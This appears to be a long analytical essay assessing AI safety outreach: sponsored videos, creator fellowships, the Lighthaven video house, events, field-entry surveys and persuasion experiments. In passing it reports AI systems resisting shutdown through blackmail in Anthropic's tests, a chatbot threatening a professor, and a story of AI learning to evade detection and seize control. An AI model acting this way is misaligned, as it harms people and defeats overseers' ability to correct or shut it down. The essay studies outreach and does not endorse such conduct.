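ControlAI got far more views by paying other creators than from its own channel. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the videos on its own channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and the first months of 2026. One video that it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode of *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million, each about 200 times the total for ControlAI's channel.

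The newspaper doesn't report what ControlAI paid for the two videos. Spartz estimates, with wide margins of error, that a creator can charge sponsors $30,000 to $70,000 for a video with a million views. At those rates, the two videos would have cost roughly $100,000 to $240,000, for fewer views than 80,000 Hours seems to have got for $126,000. But a sponsor has a good idea of the audience in advance, while a new channel may attract almost no viewers.

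Hank Green, the host who did the paid post for ControlAI, told the newspaper that he takes several views about AI seriously but leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us". His viewers may trust him more because he isn't a campaigner. But since Green himself remained unconvinced, ControlAI can't assume that 1.8 million views persuaded many people.

View counts can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to how well a video explains its argument, such as its title. Spartz made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. It flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

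### Training more creators

Chen used the research on YouTube to argue for training new video makers, then co-founded the Frame Fellowship in San Francisco to train them. Its first round, which ran for eight weeks between January and March 2026, took 11 of more than 150 applicants. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, an account by Chen's co-founder, reports that the fellowship produced more than 260 pieces of content and an estimated 7 million views. Many fellows at least doubled their audience, and 60% later received funding, contracts or partnerships from groups such as ControlAI.

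That averages about 27,000 views per piece, which is respectable for creators whose channels were mostly small. It is unknown how many of the pieces had anything to do with existential risk. Fellows had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include videos about automation at work. Some fellows were experienced and would have made popular videos that winter anyway. The programme could have estimated the difference it made by tracking the strongest applicants it turned away, which would have cost almost nothing.

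One of the co-founder's lessons is to "optimize for inputs, not outcomes". Work on inputs such as more videos and faster feedback is meant to lead to the outcomes. This is good advice for a beginner learning to make videos, but a funder should be more careful, because nobody has yet shown that the outcomes follow. The second group has 14 fellows, runs for ten weeks from 7 September 2026, and includes several people who will work inside AI safety organisations. According to *Meet the Fellows*, one of them is to help MATS attract more applicants, a result MATS could measure.

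In July 2026, nearly 60 people moved into Lighthaven in Berkeley for "Plz Don't Kill Us". They lived there rent-free on condition that they post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and anyone who missed the midnight deadline had to leave. The project's founders were Aella, a writer and sex worker with a large online following, and Ronny Fernandez, who works at Lighthaven. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, provided part of the money.

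Fernandez had doubts about it beforehand. In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, he expects the videos to be less rigorous than the field's usual output and describes a trade-off between careful argument and reach. He is comfortable with presenters' looks making people more willing to hear an argument, but not with their looks making it more convincing. He also raises the objection that sceptics often judge a cause by the average argument they hear for it, so many weaker arguments could put them off. He finds this reasonable but too clever to outweigh the simple case that people should know about a danger to their lives.

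Participants didn't have to mention AI. The organisers wanted them to keep their own style and followers, and hoped that some would become famous and could help later. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a video about the OpenAI break-in that came out of the month. Its creator, Avalon Warren, has 1.3 million followers and had mostly posted about hair, makeup and fashion. The video is close to what the organisers wanted, since her followers probably see little else about AI safety.

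Most participants had no hit, and the most viewed video was a joke about a woman who texts her ex-boyfriend. Another video, with more than 6 million views, corrected false claims about how much water data centres use. The correction was useful and probably gave viewers one less reason to be angry at AI companies, but it taught them nothing about misalignment, so its views don't belong in a total for AI safety.

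The organiser keltan hoped the programme would get more views per dollar than advertising. When it ended, the organisers had not yet done a full review but were already inviting applications for the next programme.

Fernandez told Transformer that he would encourage participants who didn't think extinction was worth worrying about to argue that. The reporter watched hundreds of their videos and never saw one that made this argument. The month at Lighthaven may have persuaded some of them, or they may not have wanted to contradict their hosts. CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored the group, doubts that such a programme can reach anyone who doesn't already agree with its founders. The reporter argues that most people who are angry about AI resent Silicon Valley for intruding on their lives, and largely see the rationalist community as part of it. Becca, an opera singer who took part, went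 to a protest against the AI race that July and felt the same "ick" she notices in her friends when AI comes up.

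## Have stories, games and social events brought people into the field?

A video can reach millions of people who never meet anybody from AI safety. A party, ceremony or protest reaches far fewer, but the people who come can talk to one another, and many come with a friend. Surveys of how people entered the field suggest that this personal contact matters, but it is much harder to tell from them whether a particular story or event brought someone in.

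### A party, a ceremony and a protest

Before one performance of the Berlin musical, fans of the show held a free party in a garden. They said in the invitation that the guests would include effective altruists, AI safety people, lovers of musicals and "those who only came because their best friend dragged them along". Guests could dress up as an AI researcher, a company founder or an AI, and explain how their character would save humanity. The most convincing guest would win an apocalypse survival kit. After about three hours everyone would walk to the theatre, and there was another party after the show.

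A reluctant friend could therefore spend longer talking to people from the field, and asking them questions, than watching the musical. But the hosts advertised the party on the effective altruism movement's own forum, so most outsiders would have needed a friend who read it, and that friend could have introduced them to AI safety at any time. The hosts don't seem to have published how many outsiders came, or how many later attended anything else. They could have found out both by listing guests on arrival and emailing them once six months later.

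Rationalists hold the Secular Solstice for one another, so the number of newcomers would be the wrong measure of its effect. Even comparing how long attendees and non-attendees stay in the community would be hard to interpret, because the most committed members are the most likely to attend.

Protests need outsiders more than ceremonies do. In March 2026 the video maker Michaël Trazzi organised a rally called Stop the AI Race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer puts the turnout at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. The speakers included Nate Soares and Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI. One sign called for a pause by anyone who wasn't "consistently candid", a phrase the OpenAI board used to explain why it fired Sam Altman in 2023. The phrase would mean little to a passer-by, as would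 the jokes about effective altruism in the Berlin musical.

The crowd was small for a city with a long history of protest and growing hostility to AI companies. Alex McCoy of Humans First thinks rich technologists' talk of extinction won't bring hundreds of people onto the street, but protests about jobs, surveillance and children will. The March turnout is consistent with his view, though one rally can't establish it. Transformer doesn't report how many of the protesters were new to the subject or how many came back.

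### How 217 people first heard

The most detailed survey of how people entered the field is now old. Open Philanthropy ran it between September and November 2020, questioning people who did "longtermist priority work" or seemed likely to. Longtermists think that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do. Many respondents worked, or planned to work, on reducing risks from advanced AI, preventing engineered pandemics, or making the EA movement larger. The survey covers a wider group than AI safety, and a few respondents worked at OpenAI, so some were helping to build AI.

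Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers to recommend promising people. As a guide, an adviser should have preferred losing a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to having the person barred from the field. Of the 242 people invited, 217 answered, and each received $200 for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. The response rate was excellent, but the survey still missed people the advisers didn't know. Eli Rose also warns in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the data mainly cover success stories. Someone who read about AI risk, took a course and then gave up was unlikely to be invited.

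Rose read each person's account of how they first came across EA or related ideas, such as rationality and existential risk, and sorted the accounts by source. Open Philanthropy reports that someone the respondent knew personally played a part in 79 of the 217 cases, or 36%. Counting only cases where that person was central lowered the share by about ten percentage points, but personal contact was still the most common source. No single individual had introduced more than two respondents.

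The difference between the two figures matters for judging what fiction achieved. If a friend mentioned *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in passing, and the respondent read all of it and then spent months on LessWrong, the rationalist community's main website, Rose credited the story and not the friend. He thought that almost anyone could have recommended the story but no other book could have replaced it, though he admitted that the distinction might be a mistake. His rule counts some people as introduced by the story who would never have opened it without a friend.

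A somewhat larger share of this group had arrived through LessWrong or the Potter story than of those who took Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which had about ten times as many respondents and didn't require an invitation. The story may have been especially good at attracting people who went on to do important work. The share may also be larger because Open Philanthropy's advisers came from fields such as technical AI safety and rationalist community-building, where the story's readers are probably more common. Chance may also explain some of the difference. School classes, for example, introduced 4% of Open Philanthropy's respondents and 2% of those in the larger survey, but a commenter calculated plausible ranges of 2.1 to 7.7% and 1.3 to 2.5%, which overlap.

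The blog *Wait But Why*, which explains superintelligence to general readers in long, chatty posts, also did better than Rose expected. It had introduced about half as many respondents as Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. This is a sign that something people read for fun can be a first step, though the blog isn't fiction.

Half the respondents had first heard of these ideas by the age of 20, and half had by 2015. Rose estimated that they came to the advisers' attention two to four years later. The survey therefore mostly reflects the mid-2010s, long before ChatGPT, the musicals or the fellowships for video makers.

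Such a record goes out of date quickly. Podcasts had introduced only about 2% of Open Philanthropy's respondents, but 15.2% of the people in Rethink Priorities' survey who joined the movement in 2020. If the delay of two to four years still holds, people who first heard about AI risk from a video in 2025 would begin to appear in a survey like Open Philanthropy's between 2027 and 2029. A funder looking at such a survey today could wrongly conclude that the videos had recruited nobody.

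### What people credited later

Open Philanthropy also measured what influenced people after they heard about the field. It first asked respondents, without showing them a list, which four things had most increased the good they expected to do. Of their 867 answers, about 62% were either too general to credit to anyone in particular or unrelated to the movement, such as a supportive family. Among the remaining 38%, organisations received roughly 40% of the credit, individual people 30%, written works 15%, and groups and discussion sites 10%.

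Written works of every kind, including the Potter story, made up about 6% of all the answers. Individual people received twice as much credit as all written works combined. But they might have had less effect without the writing, since a conversation about AI risk in 2015 would often have been about a book or a blog post.

Next, respondents rated 34 influences that Open Philanthropy had chosen. An influence scored 1 point if it had helped slightly, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, with the same number of points subtracted if it had hindered. Yudkowsky's writings were among the strongest influences by several measures, as were the works of Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer. But Yudkowsky's writings include many essays as well as the Potter story, and these results don't separate the two.

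The Centre for Effective Altruism also did well, and most of its points came from the conferences it runs for the movement. This is probably the survey's best evidence that social events matter, but it only covers events for people who are already interested. Conferences also offer career advice and a chance to meet possible employers, so a garden party can't be expected to have as much effect.

None of the top influences was a play, film or game. This is weak evidence about whether they can recruit people, because there were so few of them at the time. *Intelligence Rising* was still fairly new, and the three musicals didn't exist yet.

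The answers also depended on how Open Philanthropy asked. Local and student groups came first, or tied for first, when respondents named influences unprompted, but fourth or seventh when they worked from the list. Open Philanthropy came first or second with the list, but only 13th or 15th without it. Some respondents may have been thinking of other groups that it funded, and some may have been polite, since it funded work in their field and could see their names. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth had contradicted themselves, naming one influence as among the most important in their lives and then choosing a different one over it when they saw the list.

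People who can't rank their influences consistently will find it even harder to say what would have happened without one of them. Open Philanthropy asked respondents whether something else might have had a similar effect, but their answers were guesses.

### Who fills in the form

According to the encyclopaedia article *Rationalist community*, a quarter of the LessWrong users in a 2013 survey had found the site through the fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. But the survey covered users of a website, and someone can read LessWrong for years without working on AI safety. Survey organisers can also make a source seem more important by advertising the survey there.

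Early surveys of the EA movement had a similar problem in reverse. In 2014, 39% of respondents said they had first heard of EA through LessWrong. The organisers of one early survey had posted it on LessWrong and in Facebook groups, so they probably missed many people who only attended in-person meetings. In 2020, 12.8% of respondents had been introduced to EA by the charity 80,000 Hours, but the share fell to about 8% when analysts excluded people the charity had sent to the survey.

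The answers also vary with time and age. By the *EA Survey 2022*, people were first hearing of EA less often through LessWrong and more often through personal contact. That was how 30.2% of women and non-binary people had first heard of it, compared with 18.4% of men. If AI safety is similar, events where people bring friends may reach some of those whom blogs and fan fiction miss. *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* covers 63 British teenagers, many of whom named Leaf or Non-Trivial, two programmes for their age group.

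| Survey | Who answered | First heard through someone they knew | Other common sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | 217 people whom advisers thought promising | 36%, or about 26% on the stricter count | 80,000 Hours, LessWrong |
| Rethink Priorities, 2020 | People in the EA movement | 16.3% | 80,000 Hours 12.8% |
| *EA Survey 2022* | People in the EA movement | 22.6% | 80,000 Hours 13.5%; a book, article or blog post 13.1% |
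| Teenagers | 63 people in the UK interested in EA | 21% (friends) | Leaf 22%, school 14%, Non-Trivial 11%, Peter Singer 10% |

The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because Rose sometimes credited several sources for one person. Personal contact is at or near the top in every row. However, all four surveys are about EA or ideas close to it, and someone who enters AI safety in 2026 may never have heard of EA. A funder deciding what to support now would learn more from a survey of 200 people who started work on AI safety in the past year.

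### Rob Miles's viewers

People who credit a video maker with bringing them into the field most often name Robert Miles, as did three of the people Marcus Abramovitch questioned. Drew Spartz, who makes rival videos, says that a large share of people in the field cite Miles as their starting point, but he gives no count. *Media channels*, a directory of AI safety resources, called Miles's channel the most popular for AI safety education in March 2026. If most people in the field have watched his videos, many will name him whether or not the videos changed their plans.

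A larger number comes from an early 2021 survey by AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people who wanted to enter the field. The survey asked people interested in AI safety what they needed. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, the organiser estimates that half the respondents came from Miles's audience. She based this on when the responses arrived, presumably because many came soon after he told his viewers about the survey. At least 120 people answered the question about what would help them, so half would be 60 or more.

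This shows how people reached the survey, which isn't necessarily how they entered the field. Some of those viewers may have been interested in AI safety for years before they found Miles. Still, filling in a form about working on AI safety takes more commitment than watching a video, and most outreach creators can't point to 60 people who have done even that.

The organiser also remembers that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents wanted help that already existed but that they had never heard of. Video viewers in that position might need only a link to a reading list or a course, and the video's maker could count how many people followed it.

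### What "a tenth of the field" leaves out

People may also be shy about admitting that a story recruited them. A blogger quoted on a wiki page about *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* says he still meets bright young students from MIT who work on AI safety and publicly give a reason involving their adviser, but privately tell him it was the fan fiction. If this is common, surveys that aren't anonymous will underestimate how many people the story recruited.

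A survey of people in a field can show how many first heard of it through a novel, but not how likely the novel's readers were to join, because it leaves out the readers who didn't. Suppose 50 of a field's 500 people say they first heard of it through the same novel. If the novel had 1,000 readers, one in 20 joined, and it would be worth giving copies to as many students as possible. If it had 500,000 readers, only one in 10,000 joined, but the survey result would be the same.

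Now suppose that 35 of the 50 people the novel introduced to the field would have joined without it. They were students who liked mathematics, science fiction and long arguments, and a friend or a blog would have reached them within two years. The novel did some good by bringing them in sooner, but only the other 15 would not have joined without it.

The novel may also have recruited people who don't mention it. Another 20 members might have first heard of the field from a friend, taken no interest, and joined only after reading the novel. They would truthfully tell the survey that a friend introduced them. The novel might also have put off ten talented people who would otherwise have joined, but who read it and decided that the field was a cult. A survey of the field would not include them.

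The novel's net contribution is 15 plus 20 minus 10, or 25 people, half the number in the publisher's announcement. But if all 50 would have joined anyway, and nobody who first heard of the field from a friend needed the novel, the field has ten fewer people because of the novel. In either case, a tenth of the field would report in the survey that they first heard of it through the novel.

Starting with the readers instead of the recruits would avoid this problem, and a crowdfunding campaign in Russia has already paid to print the Potter story. Its organisers have distributed about 15,000 copies, mostly to people who had paid for one and presumably wanted to read it already. But 1,500 went to winners of olympiads (academic competitions for school pupils), who hadn't paid. One of the organisers, commenting on *No one has the ball on 1500Russian olympiad winners*, put the cost of delivering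 a copy at about $5, or roughly $7,500 for all the winners. That would be good value if it brought even one able researcher into the field who would otherwise have done something else.

According to the title of that post, nobody had taken on the job of following up with them. Someone could still compare how many of the 1,500 have since taken a course or a job in AI safety with how many winners of the same olympiads did so in the years before the books went out. But more people now enter the field every year, so the later winners would be more likely to enter it even if the books had no effect. The organisers could avoid that problem with the next batch by sending books to a randomly chosen half of the winners.

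## What tests exist of whether such outreach changes views about AI?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on any of the musicals, games, novels or films that people in AI safety have made. Researchers have instead tested reactions to Hollywood science fiction films, which don't explain misalignment. They have also tested reactions to a public talk and some short texts. The talk and most of the texts explain the danger, but they aren't fiction.

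### Films that people had already seen

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, call these weapons "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using film clichés to scare people. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this claim in a survey experiment published in 2018, which they describe in Good Authority.

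Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so they were already thinking about science fiction, and the other half answered it afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

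Neither the reminder nor the label made a significant difference overall, and Carpenter had earlier found that support for a ban campaign was the same whether or not its name included "killer robots". But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons. Answering the film questions first strengthened this opposition, though only among the keenest fans.

The result for fans is weaker than it looks. People choose which films to watch, and those who dislike autonomous weapons may simply enjoy films about killer robots. Young and Carpenter randomly assigned the reminder, but if a tenth of the sample were keen fans, each half would contain only about 50 of them. A gap of ten percentage points between such small groups could easily be due to chance.

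The lack of an overall effect is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody in the experiment watched anything. Nearly everyone in both halves had presumably grown up around *Terminator*. If such films had made the whole country warier of machines, both halves would be equally wary, and comparing them would show no effect. The experiment supports only the claim that reminding people of films they already know doesn't change their views much, which is narrower than Young and Carpenter's suggestion that popular culture may have little impact on attitudes to foreign policy. They add that few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their fears, but people can forget where they got an idea, as Max Harms did with Disney World.

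Psychologist Markus Appel and his co-authors showed some participants a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a control film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterwards, which was associated with a stronger link between such robots and their idea of themselves. This is decent evidence that a single film can change how people think about a technology. But the researchers wanted to know whether fiction makes strange machines meaningful, which is almost the opposite of warning people about them. A film about lovable household robots might have the same effect.

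*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) used a nationally representative survey panel to examine how attitudes to AI vary with news use, science fiction viewing and conversations about technology. As with Young and Carpenter's result for fans, respondents chose what they watched, so the survey can't establish that films changed their views.

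Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, still call the effects of dystopian AI stories on ordinary people's expectations under-researched. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering, and asked them to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely. The students came up with bad futures easily. Many thought of *Terminator* first, and about a third used a film as shorthand, including one who answered "Like the Matrix!", although three-quarters of the students didn't like science fiction. Their good futures were mostly short and vague, with better healthcare or less dangerous work.

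When the interviewers also asked what the students expected to happen, few treated the films as forecasts, but they thought milder versions of the same problems could be real. This partly supports the hope that fiction can show people a possibility without convincing them that it is likely. It also suggests that audiences can already imagine a robot uprising without a playwright's help. They are probably much less familiar with the idea of a machine that causes a disaster without wanting to rebel.

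### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the best measurement of a live event. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that an AI trained on human writing might be better able to understand human goals. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

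People used their phones to answer the same anonymous questions before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that nobody outside the companies did much to impede them. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoint of each range.

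About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of the 89 didn't change their estimate, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
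| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who had heard a little about the subject moved most. Their 12-point rise is noticeable, but it is what you would get if only nine of the 15 each moved up one range in the middle of the scale. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. Only one person in the sample had heard nothing about the subject, so it would take a very different event to find out how such people respond.

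The overall rise is unlikely to be luck. If each of the nine newcomers whose answers changed had been as likely to go down as up, there would have been a 1 in 512 chance of all nine going up. But politeness would also push everyone in the same direction. People had just spent an hour listening to a man argue that AI was likely to kill them, and then they answered a survey whose purpose was obvious. Anonymity reduces this demand effect but doesn't remove it.

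Kestin and Soares found that people who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign of real changes of mind. They may be right, but a respondent who wanted to show that the talk had been convincing could also raise both answers. The growth in confidence is also slightly worrying. It was largest among people who had heard only a little about the subject before, and an hour with one speaker, even one who is questioned closely, is weak grounds for confidence about the future of humanity.

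The event had no comparison group. As with a four-hour game, news is unlikely to explain the shift, but a comparison group could have shown how much people's answers change when they think about the question twice, or after any serious discussion of AI. Kestin could have randomly assigned everyone who signed up to one of two talks, the second by a different speaker on another subject, and emailed both groups a month later to see whether the difference lasted. There was no follow-up, so we only know what people thought as they were leaving.

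The audience had also chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The results leave out half the audience, including anyone who left early because they were bored or annoyed. If those 91 people didn't change their minds, the average rise for the whole audience was only about three points.

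Soares, who gave the talk and co-wrote the book, also co-wrote the study with Kestin, who chaired the conversation. They acknowledge the self-selected audience and the social pressure, but not the missing comparison group. There is no sign that they misreported anything, but it would still be better if someone who had not been on stage ran the next survey.

With these reservations, six points is a useful benchmark for a musical. A show has more time than Soares had and may be more moving, but it has to spend some of that time on its story, while he spent the whole hour on the argument.

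### Three minutes of reading

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study in which 100 people each read one of four texts about catastrophic risk. One text was a story, so the study is the nearest thing to a test of AI safety fiction. In the story, companies keep training AI systems not to misbehave, but the systems mainly learn to avoid getting caught. The systems gradually take over more of the economy until nobody can switch them off.

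The other texts reported experts' fears, explained why a system might pursue its goals in harmful ways, and compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company. Wilson then asked readers whether the text had changed their concern about catastrophic risk and support for regulating AI. He scored the answers on a scale from −1 (less) to 3 (much more).

| Text | Average time spent | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation |
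|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' fears | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| How goals go wrong | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| The eight-year-old | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Gradual loss of control (story) | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 | 2.04 |

Overall, 79% of readers said they were more concerned, including 21% who were much more concerned. Wilson concludes that people's views on AI risk are easy to influence. His study can't support that conclusion, because he never measured readers' concern beforehand and relied on them to judge their own change, immediately after reading a text plainly meant to worry them. The answers included three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less concerned". No group read about something else, so we don't know how many people would have reported more concern after three minutes on an unrelated subject.

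Twenty of the 100 readers were also Wilson's friends and relatives. He thanks them for listening to him talk about AI for months and jokes that some may have been too polite to stop him. Politeness could well have affected their survey answers too.

The story did best on both questions, but the differences between the texts were small enough that they could be due to chance. If the true differences in concern were as large as the ones Wilson saw, he would have needed about 215 readers for an 80% chance of detecting them. He recruited 80 strangers for $125.71 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. At that rate, 215 readers would have cost about $340.

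Even a significant result wouldn't have shown that the narrative form caused the effect. The story took the longest to read, opened with real incidents such as a Microsoft chatbot threatening a professor, and included a long argument about whether to release a dangerous system. A fair test would give one group the story and another group the same incidents and arguments, at the same length, without a plot.

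Larger studies have compared non-fictional messages about AI. *Is Fear Productive When Communicating AI X-risk?* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation that tested emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Fear and a credible message mattered most for making people see AI as risky. Conveying that regulation could work seemed even more important for increasing support for it. A musical in which everybody dies may frighten its audience without giving them a reason to think regulation would help.

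The danger a message describes also affects how well it works. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This fits the polls, in which extinction ranks below jobs. But a play about unemployment wouldn't serve someone who wants to explain misalignment, even if it did better in such a test.

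*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) examined whether warnings about existential risk make people less concerned about AI's present harms. According to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, the researchers ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK. Participants remained very concerned about AI's present problems after seeing dramatic warnings about the future.

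News items have produced some of the largest reported shifts. According to *AI X-risk in the News*, an item from *The Economist* raised the median level of concern by more than 2.5 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.7 points for the Fox News video. The write-up suggests that trusted sources may be more persuasive. That could be right, but neither result had a comparison group, and the items differed in many ways besides their publisher.

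### Eight pages of warnings

The most careful test of reading material was a secondary part of an experiment on whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found that such descriptions had little or no immediate effect. To check that a single reading session could change anyone's views at all, they gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages.

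The packet contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety report on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and Anthropic's account of AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulated tests. Hou and colleagues used Prolific to recruit American readers without a computing background. The readers answered three comprehension questions after each excerpt, and 97 of the 100 scored well enough for their answers to count.

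Afterwards, the 97 readers took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. These factors measure the strength of the evidence that answers changed, not the size of the change. Under the usual default settings for this kind of test, they would correspond to average shifts of roughly 0.6 and 0.35 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread in how much individuals changed. The first would be a substantial shift for an activity that took less than an hour.

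The packet didn't change all of readers' views. They were no more likely to expect AI to replace human workers, for example. Hou and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive on whether it changed views about humans losing control of AI, the topic closest to what AI safety groups care about. But they had asked different questions before and after. The first set included the mild claim that AI can influence people's opinions, and the second included the stronger claim that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Average agreement was therefore likely to drop even if nobody had changed their mind.

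The experiment's other groups help correct for this. Agreement fell by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale among people who read neutral articles about recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix. It fell by about 0.35 among those who read neutral articles about language models, and by only 0.14 among the Doomsday readers. So the Doomsday packet raised agreement by nearly 0.6 points compared with the articles on recommendation systems, but by only 0.2 compared with those on language models. The smaller difference may be due to chance. One of the neutral articles explained that nobody fully understands how language models work, which may also have unsettled readers.

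Doomsday readers also used more human terms when they described a chatbot afterwards, though this may be partly because they were describing a different picture from the one they had seen before. If the effect is real, it is a drawback for anyone trying to explain misalignment, because readers who learn to fear AI may also start to imagine it as a person with human motives. A show like the Berlin musical already risks encouraging that mistake.

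Hou and colleagues questioned everyone right after the reading and didn't follow up later. But the experiment shows that a fairly dry set of warnings can change the views of people who hadn't chosen the subject, which neither the Harvard survey nor Wilson's pilot could show.

### How many people a musical would need

Suppose the producers of a musical want to test whether their show raises outsiders' estimates of existential risk by six points, about as much as the Harvard talk did. They run a ticket lottery for outsiders, like the hypothetical theatre's, and compare winners with losers. How many people do they need in the lottery?

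The answer depends on how much people's estimates vary. Assume a standard deviation of 25 points, so that it is quite normal for one person to say 30% and another 80%. The number in each group is then:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 6² ≈ 272

The first number in the brackets sets how large a difference must be to count as more than luck. With 272 people in each group, chance alone would typically shift the gap between the two averages by about 2.1 points. By the usual standard, the producers can claim an effect if they see a gap of at least 1.96 times that, or 4.2 points. The second number gives them about an 80% chance of seeing a gap that large if the true effect is six points.

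They would therefore need 544 outsiders, half of whom would see the show. The Berlin preview in 2024 had 70. If the team had also found 70 similar people who wanted a seat and didn't get one, it would have had less than a one in three chance of detecting a six-point effect. An 80% chance would have required an effect of about 12 points, nearly twice what Soares achieved. Four evenings with as many outsiders as the preview would provide enough spectators, but the team would also need an equal number of people who lost the draw.

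The producers would need fewer people if they also asked everyone the question before the draw. People who start with a high estimate tend to end with one, and adjusting for this removes much of the variation in the final answers. If the correlation between the two answers is 0.8, they would need 98 people in each group.

Waiting a month before the final survey would mean recruiting still more people. Effects have faded in studies of climate stories, and if this one halved in a month, the producers would be looking for an effect of three points instead of six. That would quadruple the number of people needed, to about 1,090 in each group without the earlier question. If only half of them replied, as at Harvard, the producers would have to start with twice as many.

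Few theatre companies could manage that, but a film-maker could. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 for a task that took 38 minutes on average, long enough to watch *Writing Doom* and answer some questions. At that rate, paying 544 people would cost about $9,000, less than half the prize the film won. Paid viewers differ from people who click on a film or buy a ticket, but they include many who would never have chosen to see it, the outsiders the film-maker most wants to reach.

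A test of understanding, such as asking why a machine might resist being switched off, would need even fewer people. If 40% of those who missed the show and 60% of those who saw it could give a good answer, about 94 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The Berlin preview already had 70 outsiders in the room.

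## What do experiments on stories about other dangers show?

No AI safety group has run the kind of trial just described, but researchers have run dozens on dramas about other subjects, mostly health and prejudice. Their results give a rough idea of what a good film or musical about AI could do. Unlike most of the dramas in those trials, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, deals with a danger that could kill almost everybody. About 100 million Americans watched it.

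### Absorbed in a murder

Most theories of how stories persuade people start from narrative transportation. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describe a transported reader as one whose attention, feelings and mental images all focus on the story, and who temporarily loses touch with facts outside it. They expected such a reader to argue less with the story. Other psychologists had proposed that people believe what they read by default and need effort to disbelieve it, and an absorbed reader doesn't want to stop and make that effort. Stories also tend to imply beliefs without stating them, which leaves less to argue with. Absorption might also persuade by making events in a story feel like personal experience, or by leading readers to give more weight to the views of characters they like.

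Green and Brock measured absorption with 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", which readers rated on a seven-point scale, for a total between 15 and 105. Their main story, a true one from a bestseller, describes a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl called Katie to death at a shopping mall. It scored about 74 on average in one test, while a version in which a clown blowing bubbles makes Katie giggle scored 62.

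In the first experiment, 97 students read about the murder and then answered questions about the real world. The half who were more absorbed in the story thought stabbings were more common than the other half did, by about 0.4 standard deviations. They were also more in favour of restricting psychiatric patients' freedom, though that difference could be due to chance. Whether Green and Brock presented the story as fiction or as a newspaper report made no reliable difference. This is encouraging for novelists but a little alarming, because one murder is almost no evidence of how common murders are.

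To check whether people who already feared violence were more gripped by the story, Green and Brock asked 50 students about their beliefs five to nine weeks before they read it. Those beliefs didn't predict how absorbed the students became.

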